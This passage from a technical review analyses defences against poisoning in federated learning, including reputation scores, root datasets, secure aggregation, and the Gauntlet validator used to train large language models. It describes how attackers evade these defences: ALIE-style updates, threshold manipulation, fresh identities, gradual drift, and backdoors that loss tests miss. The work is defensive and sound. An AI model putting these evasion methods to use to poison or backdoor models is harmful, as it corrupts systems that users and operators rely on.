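Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE for 200 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each. Their "adaptive" attackers sent honest updates 70% of the time and harmful ones the other 30%. The table shows FLARE's accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
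|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping in every round | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Adaptive, 30% of the time | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Adaptive, FLARE without its reputation decay | 84.7% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

Switching between good and bad behaviour gained these attackers nothing, and reputation decay, which makes trust fall faster than it recovers, improved results by five to eight percentage points. But these attackers misbehaved 30% of the time, slightly above the 25% at which FLARE's additions and deductions balance, and an attacker who knew the rule would have stayed below 25%. It is also unclear how much the additions and deductions matter, because the published algorithm recomputes each participant's score from the three signals in every round.

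The ALIE attack works without clients changing their behaviour. Colluding clients estimate how much honest updates vary and send a harmful update within that range. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this left the model's accuracy not far above the 10% expected from guessing. None of FLARE's three signals reliably flagged these clients, so their reputations stayed good.

Attackers could also exploit FLARE's threshold in a way that Younesi and colleagues did not test. To avoid excluding too many clients, the server lowers the threshold by 0.5 times the share of clients it finds suspicious. If an attacker adds enough conspicuous fake clients to raise that share to 40%, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3 early in training, and the cutoff for exclusion falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The attacker's less conspicuous clients can then stay, even though the server excludes the conspicuous ones.

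Rahmati and Rahmati ran 100 rounds with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. A fifth of the clients behaved honestly until round 10 and then began reversing their updates. Their reputation scores fell from around 1 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Between rounds 40 and 50, some attackers sent honest updates for a while and their scores partly recovered. Rahmati and Rahmati argue that the moving average prevents a quick return to trust. By their formula, though, a client with a score of 0.3 would rise back above 0.5 after four rounds if its updates agreed closely with the others.

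In a separate test with 40% of clients reversing their updates, accuracy stayed above 94%, compared with 91% for the median and 52% for plain averaging. The practical value of these results is uncertain because the design also uses secure aggregation and the paper does not explain how the server would get the individual updates it needs to compute the cosines.

DROP deals with a different kind of change, which is that the mix of participants varies from round to round. Even if most clients are honest, a random draw can produce a round with a malicious majority. With 40 malicious clients among 100 and 20 places per round, this happens about 10% of the time. Syros and colleagues put it at about a third, using a formula that overstates it. The server sorts each round's updates into two clusters and gives penalty points to clients in the smaller one, which it treats as suspicious. Clients can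 work off these points by landing in the larger cluster in later rounds. The server excludes clients with points left from contributing to the model, and it can ban repeat offenders. If most rounds have an honest majority, the scores can make up for an occasional round with a malicious one.

The simplest version, DROPlet, uses only the clusters and the penalty points. With 40% of clients malicious and moderately heavy poisoning, it kept the attack success rate below 1% on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST. But on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, the backdoor succeeded over 99% of the time. With 20% of clients malicious and half as much poisoning, the backdoor succeeded 91% of the time on CIFAR-10. On EMNIST, the same attack succeeded 1.5% of the time with evenly distributed data and 93% with very unevenly distributed data. The penalty points could not separate honest from malicious updates where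 the clusters no longer did.

Bouchiha and Blanc varied the round in which a backdoor attack began. Detection stayed at 98% to 99% whether the attack started in round 0, 30 or 60, but false alarms rose with later starts, from 7% to 18% and then 26% for Multi-Krum, and from 0% to 7% and then 13% for R2-NNM. Bouchiha and Blanc attribute this to attackers having longer to blend in. A simpler explanation, at least for Multi-Krum, is that it keeps 13 of the 20 updates in every round, so all seven it rejects before an attack begins come from honest clients. With no attackers at all, it flagged 35% of honest clients, which is seven in 20.

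None of these tests included an attacker who used the update rule to decide when to attack. Rahmati and Rahmati assume attackers who know the whole algorithm, but their experiments use standard attacks, and they concede that someone who studied the detector could evade it. In the tests of DROP, the same clients were malicious throughout. A suitable test would let attackers estimate their own scores and attack whenever those scores were high enough to absorb the penalty. The existing evidence shows that reputation can work against persistent and clumsy attackers, but there is little evidence about careful ones.

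### One-shot attacks and compromised clients

A reputation score cannot stop a client from misusing trust it has already earned. Sheikhi and colleagues cite *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which found that a single attacker can plant a backdoor in one round by modifying and enlarging its update. Even if the server notices and cuts the client's score to zero, the backdoor is already in the model. Limiting the length of updates reduces this risk more directly. FLARE shortens long updates to the median length, so one of ten participants can supply only about a tenth of the change, but this also shortens unusually long updates from honest clients.

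An attacker can also take over a client that has long been honest. Rahmati and Rahmati point out that many industrial devices lack secure storage for cryptographic keys. An attacker who extracts a device's key can send updates as that device and benefit from its reputation.

Discounting old evidence quickly limits how much an attacker gains by taking over a client with a good reputation, but some systems do the reverse. Bouchiha and Blanc give past behaviour more weight as a client completes more training tasks. This protects an experienced honest client from one bad result, but if an attacker takes over that client, its reputation falls more slowly than a newcomer's would.

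FLARE and KeTS compare a client with its own past, which can expose a sudden takeover, but an attacker can shift its updates gradually instead. Younesi and colleagues tested a similar attack, which mixes honest updates with a small, constant drift. Under that attack, FLARE's accuracy on SVHN was 51%.

### New identities and honest newcomers

A client with a ruined reputation can leave and enrol again under another name. How much it gains depends on the starting score. The following figures show this for the moving average with a cut-off of 0.5, again assuming that the server recognises every attack.

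| Starting score | Attacks the server uses before excluding a new identity | Honest rounds before the server uses a newcomer's updates | Honest rounds before a newcomer reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 22 |

If new clients start with a score of 1, as in two of the systems (Rahmati and Rahmati; Assumpcao and Villas), an attacker with a supply of new identities can attack in every round without ever behaving honestly. A low starting score makes each identity less useful to the attacker, but it also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. A server that starts them at 0 ignores their first seven updates, which may reflect rare data that the model lacks.

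Selecting clients by reputation lengthens a newcomer's wait. In Rahmati and Rahmati's experiments, the 14 highest-scoring clients were selected automatically and the other 36 competed for six places. If newcomers started with a score of 0.5 instead of 1, they would at first take part in about one round in six, so completing sixteen honest rounds would take about 96 rounds of training, almost the whole run.

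Slow recovery and rapid forgetting both penalise honest clients. An honest client that loses its reputation through a faulty sensor or a run of false alarms must wait as long as a reformed attacker to regain it, and has the same incentive to enrol again. If scores also decay while a client is away, clients with irregular connections keep losing the trust they have earned.

Younesi and colleagues assume that clients cannot forge identities, and Rahmati and Rahmati do not test against fake identities. The assumption is reasonable when the clients are known organisations. Where anyone can join, the operator has to make identities costly, for example by requiring a deposit, as Bouchiha and Blanc suggest. A deposit large enough to deter an attacker may also keep out honest participants with little money.

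## Use of reference data and reputation outside the laboratory

The example of Google employees typing on Gboard to produce root data comes from Cao and colleagues, who cite a post on Google's research blog, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017). The post does not mention employees typing or a root dataset. In it, McMahan and Ramage announce a test of federated learning for suggesting search queries, and say only that they hope to improve the keyboard's language models. Google may have collected text from employees at some point, but the post is not evidence that it did, or that it scored clients against such text.

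### What Google did with text on its servers

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes how Google compared a federated model for next-word prediction with a second model trained on its servers. The text on the servers came from users who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. After removing identifying details, Google trained the second model on about 7.5 billion sentences. It used a separate sample of 25,000 sentences to measure how often each model predicted the next word correctly.

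Evaluating a finished model does not score individual clients. The server added each phone's update to a running total in memory and then discarded it, so it kept no data for computing reputation scores. Even a saved record would have held little about each client, because training involved 1.5 million clients and took 3,000 rounds of 100 to 500 updates each, or about one update per client.

The paper also shows how far a real company's reference data can differ from its clients' data:

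| Type of app | Share of text on Google's servers | Share of text on users' phones |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 66% |
| Web input | 35% | 5% |
| Social media | Not listed | 16% |
| Long-form text | 5% | Not listed |
| Other | Not listed | 12% |

On the server's text, the two models did almost equally well. The server-trained model's first suggestion was right for 16.5% of words and the federated model's for 16.4%. On text stored on phones, the federated model was better, with 15.8% against 15.0%. A test on the server's data would therefore have missed the improvement from training on phones. Collecting more of the server's text would not have helped, because the logs it came from covered only Google's own apps and cut messages down to short phrases.

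Google later relied more on other sources of data. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained Gboard models on public web pages before federated training, which saved about 1,000 rounds. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) uses large language models to produce more suitable text for this initial training, and suggests that the text could also be used for evaluation on the server. For speech, Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* invites users to donate short recordings, which human reviewers may transcribe. The transcribed recordings could make a good root dataset for a speech model, but the only use Google describes is improving its speech technology through conventional training.

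### Objections to root data for phones

Tripathi and colleagues object that a server training a model on phones often has no labelled data, and that collecting some would undermine the reason for using federated learning. The lack of labels is more of a problem for photographs than for text, where the next word in a sentence serves as the label. Collecting data would undermine the purpose of federated learning only if the data came from users, not if it were public text or text that people are paid to write.

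Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust but write that a root dataset violates the principle that the server should store no client data. Gboard's logs show that a company can compromise by storing text from users who consent and training on everyone else's text on their devices. The drawback is the mismatch in the table above.

Consortia of organisations may need root data less. Mouri and colleagues argue that coordinated poisoning is unrealistic among hospitals or companies, because an attacker would have to break into several well-monitored networks. This argument doesn't cover a single compromised member, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Cao and colleagues cite WeBank and MELLODDY as users of federated learning, but don't say that either uses root data.

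### Scoring updates that the server cannot see

An update can reveal private data even though the data stay on the phone. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered the words a user had typed, largely in order. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. Secure aggregation guards against such attacks by hiding individual updates from the server, but the server then cannot score them.

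The three clients in the earlier FLTrust example sent the updates (0.8, 0.6), (−3, 0) and (2, 9.8). Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only their sum, (−0.2, 10.4). It could calculate that the sum was almost at a right angle to its own update of (1, 0), but it could not identify which client was responsible or give the clients different weights.

Xu and colleagues report more than 20 language models for Google's Gboard, of which two used secure aggregation. For the others, the server could in principle have scored individual updates. However, all of these models have differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one user. The guarantee is stronger when each phone takes part less often, so Google makes phones wait before taking part again. This makes reputation scores less useful, because the server receives few updates from each phone. For one Spanish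 model, at least 313 rounds passed before any phone took part again, so a phone could contribute at most about ten times over 3,000 rounds.

Differential privacy also requires a limit on the length of each update, which would reduce the harm a malicious phone could do if the phone applied it. But in the published algorithm for secure aggregation, each phone shortens its own update, and the server cannot check that it did. The protocol uses whole numbers up to a maximum large enough to hold the sum over all phones. A phone running modified software could therefore send a value as large as the maximum permitted for all the phones in the round combined, unless another safeguard stopped it.

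One compromise would be to score groups of phones. Xu and colleagues used rounds of 6,500 phones. A server could split these into 65 groups of 100, add up each group's updates without seeing the individual updates, and compare each sum with the root data. But if 1% of phones were malicious, about 63% of the groups would contain at least one, and rejecting those groups would discard most of the honest phones. With groups of ten, only about 10% would contain a malicious phone, but a sum of ten updates hides much less about each user. McMahan and Ramage describe a protocol that reveals a result only after hundreds or thousands of phones have contributed.

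A secure enclave could score each update separately and release only the combined result. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expect such hardware to play a larger role in Gboard's future features. By the most favourable estimate, DiverseFL would need about 21 enclaves for a round of 6,500 phones. FLTrust would probably need fewer, because it computes only one reference update. Users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the server's operator.

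A phone could also attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update meets some condition, such as a maximum length. Proving agreement with the root data would be harder, because the server's own update should stay secret from clients who might be malicious.

### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Open networks that train language models already combine tests on trusted data with a rating kept over time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system of the Templar network. Templar runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in digital tokens. Anyone can join as a "peer", the equivalent of a client, without identification or approval. A "validator" judges the peers' updates in each round:

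1. The validator assigns each peer its own portion of the training text. The peer trains on it and uploads an update to cloud storage within a set time.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many peers. It looks at whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the peer's copy of the model is roughly up to date.
3. It picks five peers at random and measures how far a small step along each one's update would reduce the loss on a random sample of text, as in Zeno but without the penalty for long updates.
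4. It ranks the five peers by this result and adjusts their ratings in OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The raw results vary a lot from round to round, but the order of the peers is more stable.
5. It repeats the loss test on the text assigned to each peer. A peer gets +1 if its update helps more on its own text than on the random sample, and −1 if it helps less. The validator keeps a moving average of these marks, and reduces the average by a quarter whenever the peer fails a quick check.
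6. It multiplies the moving average by the rating to get the peer's score. The 15 peers with the highest scores contribute equally to the new model, and the validator ignores the others.

The fifth step deals with copying, which is tempting because peers can see each other's uploads. A copied update has no particular advantage on the text assigned to the copier, so the copier's marks and score both average about zero.

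The payment formula discourages people from registering many weak peers. It squares the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score. If the lowest score is 0, one peer with a score of 10 earns as much as 100 peers with a score of 1 each earn combined.

Gauntlet avoids the hardest problem with root data because its training text is public. The validator can test updates on random samples of the same text that the peers are supposed to use. A server can do the same in volunteer computing, the setting that suits Zeno. Gauntlet's success is therefore weak evidence that a server could obtain equally good reference data for private messages or medical records.

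Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer's malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that a peer with a good record can send a harmful update before its score falls. If 24 peers take part and the validator tests five per round, a peer that turns malicious has a 79% chance of escaping the loss test for one round and a 50% chance for three rounds in a row. To limit the damage, Templar rescales all updates to the same length, so no peer supplies much more than a fifteenth of the total.

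Like other loss tests, this one could miss a backdoor. A peer that trained properly on its assigned text but also on some examples with a trigger could still earn a high score.

### Two training runs

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The model did about as well as a centrally trained one of the same size. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and they scored 71.4% and 71.9% respectively on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. In separate simulations, the ratings correctly favoured a peer that trained on twice as much data and penalised one that was three rounds behind, but neither peer was an attacker. Lidin and colleagues write that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of malicious or faulty peers, but they give no figures.

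*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step and the validator used 16.9 of them, and never more than 20. Templar expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so a convincing fake peer would cost far more than a fake phone.

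The validator thus left out about 7.5 updates per step, or 31%. This is not a rate of detected attacks, because the system deliberately keeps more peers active than it needs so that others can quickly replace those that drop out. The cap of 20 probably doesn't explain all the omissions, since an average of about three fewer peers contributed. The paper also mentions failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying, but doesn't give separate figures for them.

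The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 65.6% and 84.3% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B. These results show that a validator can test and rate strangers' contributions throughout a large training run and still produce a useful model. They also show that nobody succeeded in ruining the model's general performance. But the scores could be the same whether nobody attacked, Gauntlet stopped a skilled attacker, or an attacker planted a backdoor that no benchmark triggers. A better test would be to hire people to submit updates with a harmless backdoor during a live run and count how many the validator accepts.

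The evidence on gaming is weaker still. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an article on an enthusiasts' site, Templar withheld 95% of peers' rewards after the 72-billion-parameter run and would withhold all of them if it detected gaming. The rule shows that Templar's operators expected people to try gaming the system, but not that anyone was caught.

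Gauntlet also depends on who runs it. Bittensor combines several validators' scores to set payments, but in the 2025 design the validator with the most tokens at stake alone chose the 15 contributing peers. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports its allegation that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, holds authority over a system presented as having no controlling party. Covenant AI also accused him of suspending its token payments, but he said he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Gauntlet uses payments to encourage honest work, so anyone who could cut them off could weaken the defence, although this dispute was not about poisoning.

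## Whether the anchor can itself be assured

Whoever controls a trust anchor controls the defence built on it. In Gauntlet the anchor is the validator and the payments, and in FLTrust it is a file of about 100 examples and the server that reads it. An operator who wants hospitals, banks or phone users to rely on such a defence has to give them some reason to trust its anchor.

Safety-critical industries set out such reasons in a safety case, also called an assurance argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". It divides a claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A doubt that would undermine a sub-claim is called a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions behind each defeater, for example that some data are representative, so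 that reviewers know when a change in circumstances requires a new assessment.

An open defeater, or unresolved doubt, does not necessarily invalidate the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for advanced AI and treats such doubts as places that need more evidence or better reasoning, but it lists one doubt that neither could settle.

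### The claim and its five parts

Suppose an operator claims that its model is protected from poisoning by its clients, and that the defence uses a root dataset. The claim needs all five of these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Best evidence | What would defeat it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root dataset was clean when the operator collected it | Records of who made each example, plus inspection | Poison that inspectors cannot see, or a dishonest contributor | Outside inspectors |
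| Nobody has altered it since | A digital fingerprint published at collection | An unrecorded replacement | An auditor with a copy of the data |
| It represents the present population | A second dataset from an independent source | A group missing from both, or a recent change in the population | An outside collector, in part |
| Scores computed from it separate harmful from harmless updates | Trial attacks on the real system | A kind of attack that nobody tried | Hired attackers |
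| The server applies the scores as stated | Cryptographic proofs, or an auditor's repeat of the calculation | A server that controls which clients take part | Clients or an auditor |

If reviewers are 90% confident in each sub-claim and the doubts are independent, they can be only 59% confident in the whole claim.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says developers have to show both that they set the right requirements for the data and that the data meet them. A root dataset may meet an operator's requirement for ten examples of every letter and still contain only capitals, because the requirement failed to specify lowercase letters. Operators have little official help in setting requirements. A policy article from the University of Southampton notes that the UK has no standard or certification process that defines a trusted training dataset.

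### Clean when collected

If employees create the root data, a record of who made each example may be the best evidence available. If the data come from outside, the operator has to rely partly on inspection, which works well only if the inspectors can recognise poison.

To be 95% confident that less than 1% of a source is poisoned, an operator would need 299 clean results from randomly drawn items, if inspectors never missed poison. With 1% of the source poisoned, the probability of n clean results would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. But in the trial with professional labellers, inspectors missed about 86% of images in which the attacker had altered only the picture. At that rate, each item drawn would reveal poison with probability 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.0014, and the operator would need about 2,140 clean results.

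| Inspectors | Clean results needed to show under 1% poisoned | To show under 0.05% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 299 | 5,990 |
| Miss 11% (image and label changed) | 336 | 6,730 |
| Miss 86% (image only changed) | 2,140 | 42,800 |

The last column matters more for a root dataset. If 1% of the source is poisoned, a random set of 100 examples contains at least one poisoned example 63% of the time. For a 95% chance of a clean set, the poisoned share must be about 0.05% or less.

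Inspectors who caught every poisoned item could check the 100 root examples directly, without assessing their source. But checking every example achieves little if inspectors miss 86% of poisoned items. If the set contained one poisoned example, they would have a 14% chance of catching it. An attacker would have to plant 20 before they had a 95% chance of catching at least one.

These figures assume that clean items always pass, but the inspectors in the trial also flagged 9% of clean images. Among 2,140 clean images they would wrongly flag about 195, and the operator would need a more reliable check to clear them, such as tracing each file to its photographer. Without one, the operator could only compare the share of flagged images with the share expected from a clean source. Poisoning 1% of the source would raise the flagged share from 9.13% to about 9.18%, and the operator would have to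 inspect roughly 950,000 images to distinguish that increase from chance.

Random selection protects better than inspection against an attacker outside the company. Zeng and colleagues cite backdoors that work when as little as 0.01% to 0.05% of the training data is poisoned, so an attacker has little reason to poison more of a public source. At 0.05%, a random set of 100 examples is clean 95% of the time without inspection. This protection disappears if the attacker can predict which items the operator will draw, or if the attacker is the employee who draws them. The operator can reduce both risks by fixing the list of items first and then selecting from it with a public random number, such as a later lottery result.

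### Unaltered since

It is much easier to show that nobody has changed the dataset. A hash function turns a file into a short string, its fingerprint, which changes if even one pixel does. If the operator publishes the fingerprint on the day of collection, an auditor with access to the file can recompute it at any time and compare the two. The operator should add secret random characters to the file before computing the fingerprint, so that an attacker cannot use it to confirm a guess about the contents.

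The US standards agency, NIST (2025), suggests similar measures for training data in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and lists access controls and ways to prove the data's origin and integrity. These measures suit a root dataset especially well because it is small and few people need access to it.

A matching fingerprint does not rule out poison that was in the file from the start. Fingerprints also become less useful when the operator keeps the data up to date, because each update needs a new fingerprint and the new examples may not be clean. The real attacks that NIST describes, on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all exploited systems that kept learning from new data. Updating a root dataset with material from users would give attackers the same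 opportunity.

### Representative of the present clients

Representativeness is the hardest sub-claim to support. The operator would have to compare the root dataset with the clients' data, but only the clients can see those data, and the operator is supposed to use the root dataset to judge those same clients.

Under the AMLAS guidance, developers should check data for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In one of its examples, 93.6% of the patients behind a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure were male. In another, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A root dataset of 100 examples could cover at most 0.6% of them. According to the guidance, full coverage is impossible for most systems, and developers should identify the gaps and explain why they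 are tolerable. A list of the gaps in a root dataset would also show which honest clients' updates are likely to be given less weight.

To find the gaps, an operator has to know what the full population looks like. Clients can report statistics such as the share of their examples in each class, with noise or secure aggregation hiding the individual reports, but malicious clients can lie. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious and a class makes up 10% of the honest clients' data. If each client's percentages must add up to 100 and all reports count equally, the attackers can make the class appear to be anywhere from 8% to 28% of the total. If the reported numbers have no limits, a single client can move the average by any amount.

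*TriGuard-FL* builds its reference from such reports. Each client runs its data through the model, calculates the average and spread of the internal features, adds noise, and sends these figures to the server, which averages them. In the published algorithm, each client also computes its own trust score from its distance to this reference, so a malicious client could falsify the score too. Replacing the average with a median would limit the effect of false reports, but only if most clients are honest, and the root dataset was meant to remove the need for that assumption.

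False statistics do less harm if the operator uses them only to decide where to collect more data. An exaggerated report might then waste some effort, but it could not put a poisoned example into the root dataset. Attackers can do more harm by making a group look smaller than it is, because the operator may then not look for it. Even honest reports cover only the categories that someone thought to count.

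An auditor can instead examine samples of real records at some clients. This is practical for hospitals or banks, though it gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. The auditor should choose the clients and records at random, since a malicious client would otherwise show only its good records. If each client publishes a fingerprint of its dataset before the audit, it cannot replace records after learning which ones the auditor wants to see. It could still have invented records before publishing the fingerprint, so the auditor should trace some of them to a separate source, such as a hospital's billing system.

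Attested hardware on the clients would not replace such an audit. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors each client's training program and sends the server a signed report. The system can expose a client that tampers with the program or its data during training, but *TriGuard-FL* points out that the server cannot judge the quality of data inside such hardware.

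Malicious clients cannot distort a second dataset that an outside organisation collects without their help. The server can train on each dataset and measure the cosine similarity between the two updates. As a baseline, it can do the same with two random halves of one dataset, keeping all the training samples the same size. If the updates from the two datasets agree much less than those from the two halves, at least one dataset is unrepresentative.

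Agreement between the sources is weaker evidence, because both may lack the same group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, two random samples of 100 both miss it only 13% of the time, but two sources that exclude the group always miss it. The safety case for advanced AI records a similar doubt about two of its claims, which rest on the same method of evaluation. The second dataset should therefore come from a different kind of source, for example paid volunteers if the first came from public websites. It also has to be recent, and the operator has to repeat the comparison as the population changes.

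### Scores that separate harmful from harmless updates

Even a clean and representative root dataset is of little use if poisoned updates score as well as honest ones. No valid theorem rules this out for FLTrust, so the evidence has to come from having people who know how the defence works run trial attacks on the operator's own system. NIST warns that determined attackers can get past robust aggregation rules by designing attacks that meet the rules' conditions.

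The AMLAS guidance recommends hiding the final test data from developers so that they cannot fit the model to particular tests. Trial attacks should likewise be hidden from the people who set a defence's thresholds. The testers should also record how much weight honest clients lose, using test data from outside the root dataset's source, because data from the same source will give the tests the same gaps as the scores.

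If 30 trial attacks all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar attacks would succeed. The operator learns little about other kinds of attack. NIST cites research showing that, without an assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. The operator can therefore support this sub-claim only for stated attacks, a stated share of malicious clients and a stated amount of skew, since the breaking point under skew varies by task.

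### Compromise of the server or an insider

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not compromise the server. Every server-side defence needs this assumption, because whoever controls the server can ignore the aggregation rule and publish any model. But a root dataset gives attackers another target. An attacker may need around 50 of 100 clients to defeat a majority-based rule, whereas corrupting a root dataset may require only one employee who labels or stores the data.

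Split custody makes a single corrupt insider less dangerous. An operator could require two people from different departments to approve every change to the root data. *PRoVeFL* (2026) applies the same principle to the server by having two servers process the clients' encrypted updates and check each other's results against values that the clients published. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decrypted result, and the round stops. Two colluding servers could still cheat, and a single malicious one could keep halting the training.

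Another option is to have several organisations each hold a root dataset, score every update against all of them, and use the median score. Suppose two clean datasets give a malicious update scores of 0.10 and 0.15, and a poisoned one gives it 0.60. The mean is 0.28, but the median is 0.15. If each dataset has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of three are compromised is 0.7%. This method again relies on an uncompromised majority, but among three known custodians instead of thousands of unknown clients. However, an honest client whose kind of data appears in only one dataset might score 0, 0 and 0.70, giving it a median of 0.

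Attested hardware can show which program a server is running. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the processor produces a report with a fingerprint of the code, signed with a key that the processor's manufacturer has endorsed. Clients can compare this fingerprint with that of the published program. The report could also include a fingerprint of the root dataset.

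However, the hardware does not control what reaches the program. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) shows that a malicious operator can block some clients' messages, or restore an earlier saved state and rerun client selection until it gets the clients it wants. In one test, the operator excluded 25 of the 30 clients that held pictures of trucks, and the model became poor at recognising trucks. The operator does not need to know in advance who holds which pictures, because it can exclude different groups and watch how the model changes. An operator could bias a model this way without touching the root dataset or the scores.

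To prevent this, Wu and colleagues spread the work over several attested servers that keep a shared record nobody can rewrite. The lead server needs responses from enough of the others before it combines the updates, so it cannot secretly leave clients out. The system ran on 50 machines in three data centres with up to 3,400 clients. Physical access, which an insider at a data centre may have, remains a problem. SecurityWeek reports an attack that uses such access to defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD processors, and both companies say their products do not cover such attacks.

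### Proofs that the server followed the rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use such proofs to check a server. Clients first publish commitments, which are like sealed envelopes. Outsiders cannot read the number inside, and the client cannot change it later. The server receives the numbers privately and proves three things:

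- It correctly computed the cosine between each client's update and the mean of all the updates.
- It excluded exactly those updates whose cosine was below the threshold.
- It averaged the remaining updates correctly.

The proof must cover every valid commitment published before the deadline, so the server cannot leave out a client whose commitment is on the public record. Outsiders do not learn which clients the server excluded, or how many, so attackers get less feedback for crafting updates that only just pass the threshold. In the tests, the server could produce the proofs and others could check them within minutes. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average.

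This method has no root dataset. It compares updates with the clients' own mean, and Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that at most half the clients are malicious. If it were adapted to FLTrust, the server would also have to prove that its reference update came from training on a committed root dataset. That would probably take much more computation. The method is fast only because it uses simple arithmetic and comparisons, and training a neural network involves far more complicated steps.

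Other designs make the clients prove their scores. In *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each client computes its own FLTrust score and proves that it did so correctly, so the server can use the score without seeing the client's update. This solves the conflict between scoring and secure aggregation, but each client needs the server's reference update to compute its score. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has the same drawback, because its clients download a reference model trained on the server's clean data.

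An attacker who knows the reference update can choose the exact cosine between it and a malicious update. A malicious update with cosine c gets a weight proportional to c, and its component perpendicular to the reference is √(1 − c²) times the update's full length. The update therefore pushes the model sideways by an amount proportional to c√(1 − c²). This expression is about 0.2 at a cosine of 0.2, which is typical of the malicious clients in the sketch experiment, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a cosine of about 0.71. If there are too few attackers for their scores to affect the total weight much, knowing the reference could let each one push the model sideways about two and a half times as far.

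How much this matters depends on the defence. In Cao and colleagues' original tests, the attackers had the server's update, yet the untargeted attack designed against FLTrust did little damage. Zhao and Wan's guarantee, by contrast, depends on keeping the root data secret.

A trusted auditor is a simpler alternative to cryptographic proofs. The server computes its reference update from only about 100 examples, so the auditor can repeat the calculation for past rounds with little computation and check the scores. The server has to save the models, the clients' updates and the random numbers it used, and publish a hash of these records before the auditor chooses which rounds to check. If the server cheated in 5% of rounds, checking 59 random rounds would expose it with 95% probability. The auditor would see the clients' updates, so this method is better suited to a consortium than to phones.

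### Comparison with the honest-majority premise

In an open network, a root dataset is much easier to check than an honest majority. An auditor can examine 100 examples, confirm their fingerprint and repeat the server's calculations, but cannot find out who controls thousands of phones. In a small consortium, an honest majority may be easier to check. If ten hospitals train a model together, contracts, identity checks and site visits could give good evidence that at least six are honest, while it might be very hard to show that 100 images represent the patients of all ten.

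An honest majority is not sufficient either, because majority-based rules can discard honest clients with unusual data. Anyone who relies on such a rule also has to show that honest clients are similar enough for it to work. This is as hard to verify as whether a root dataset is representative, and for the same reason.

Either premise can fail without the operator noticing. According to NIST, attacks that degrade the whole model usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy. Detecting them this way requires clean, representative test data, which an operator without a root dataset may lack. A backdoor can stay hidden whichever premise the defence relies on.

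Faults in a root dataset can be hard to notice. Extreme skew may ruin the model, which makes the fault obvious, but leaving out a small group barely changes the overall accuracy, and it harms people even when nobody is attacking. A poisoned root dataset is also hard to detect from the scores, because the malicious clients it favours look trustworthy.

Trust scores can still give some warning if honest clients' data drift away from the root data, because the average score will probably fall over time. An influx of malicious clients could also lower the average, so the operator would need fresh data from outside the client population to tell which had happened.
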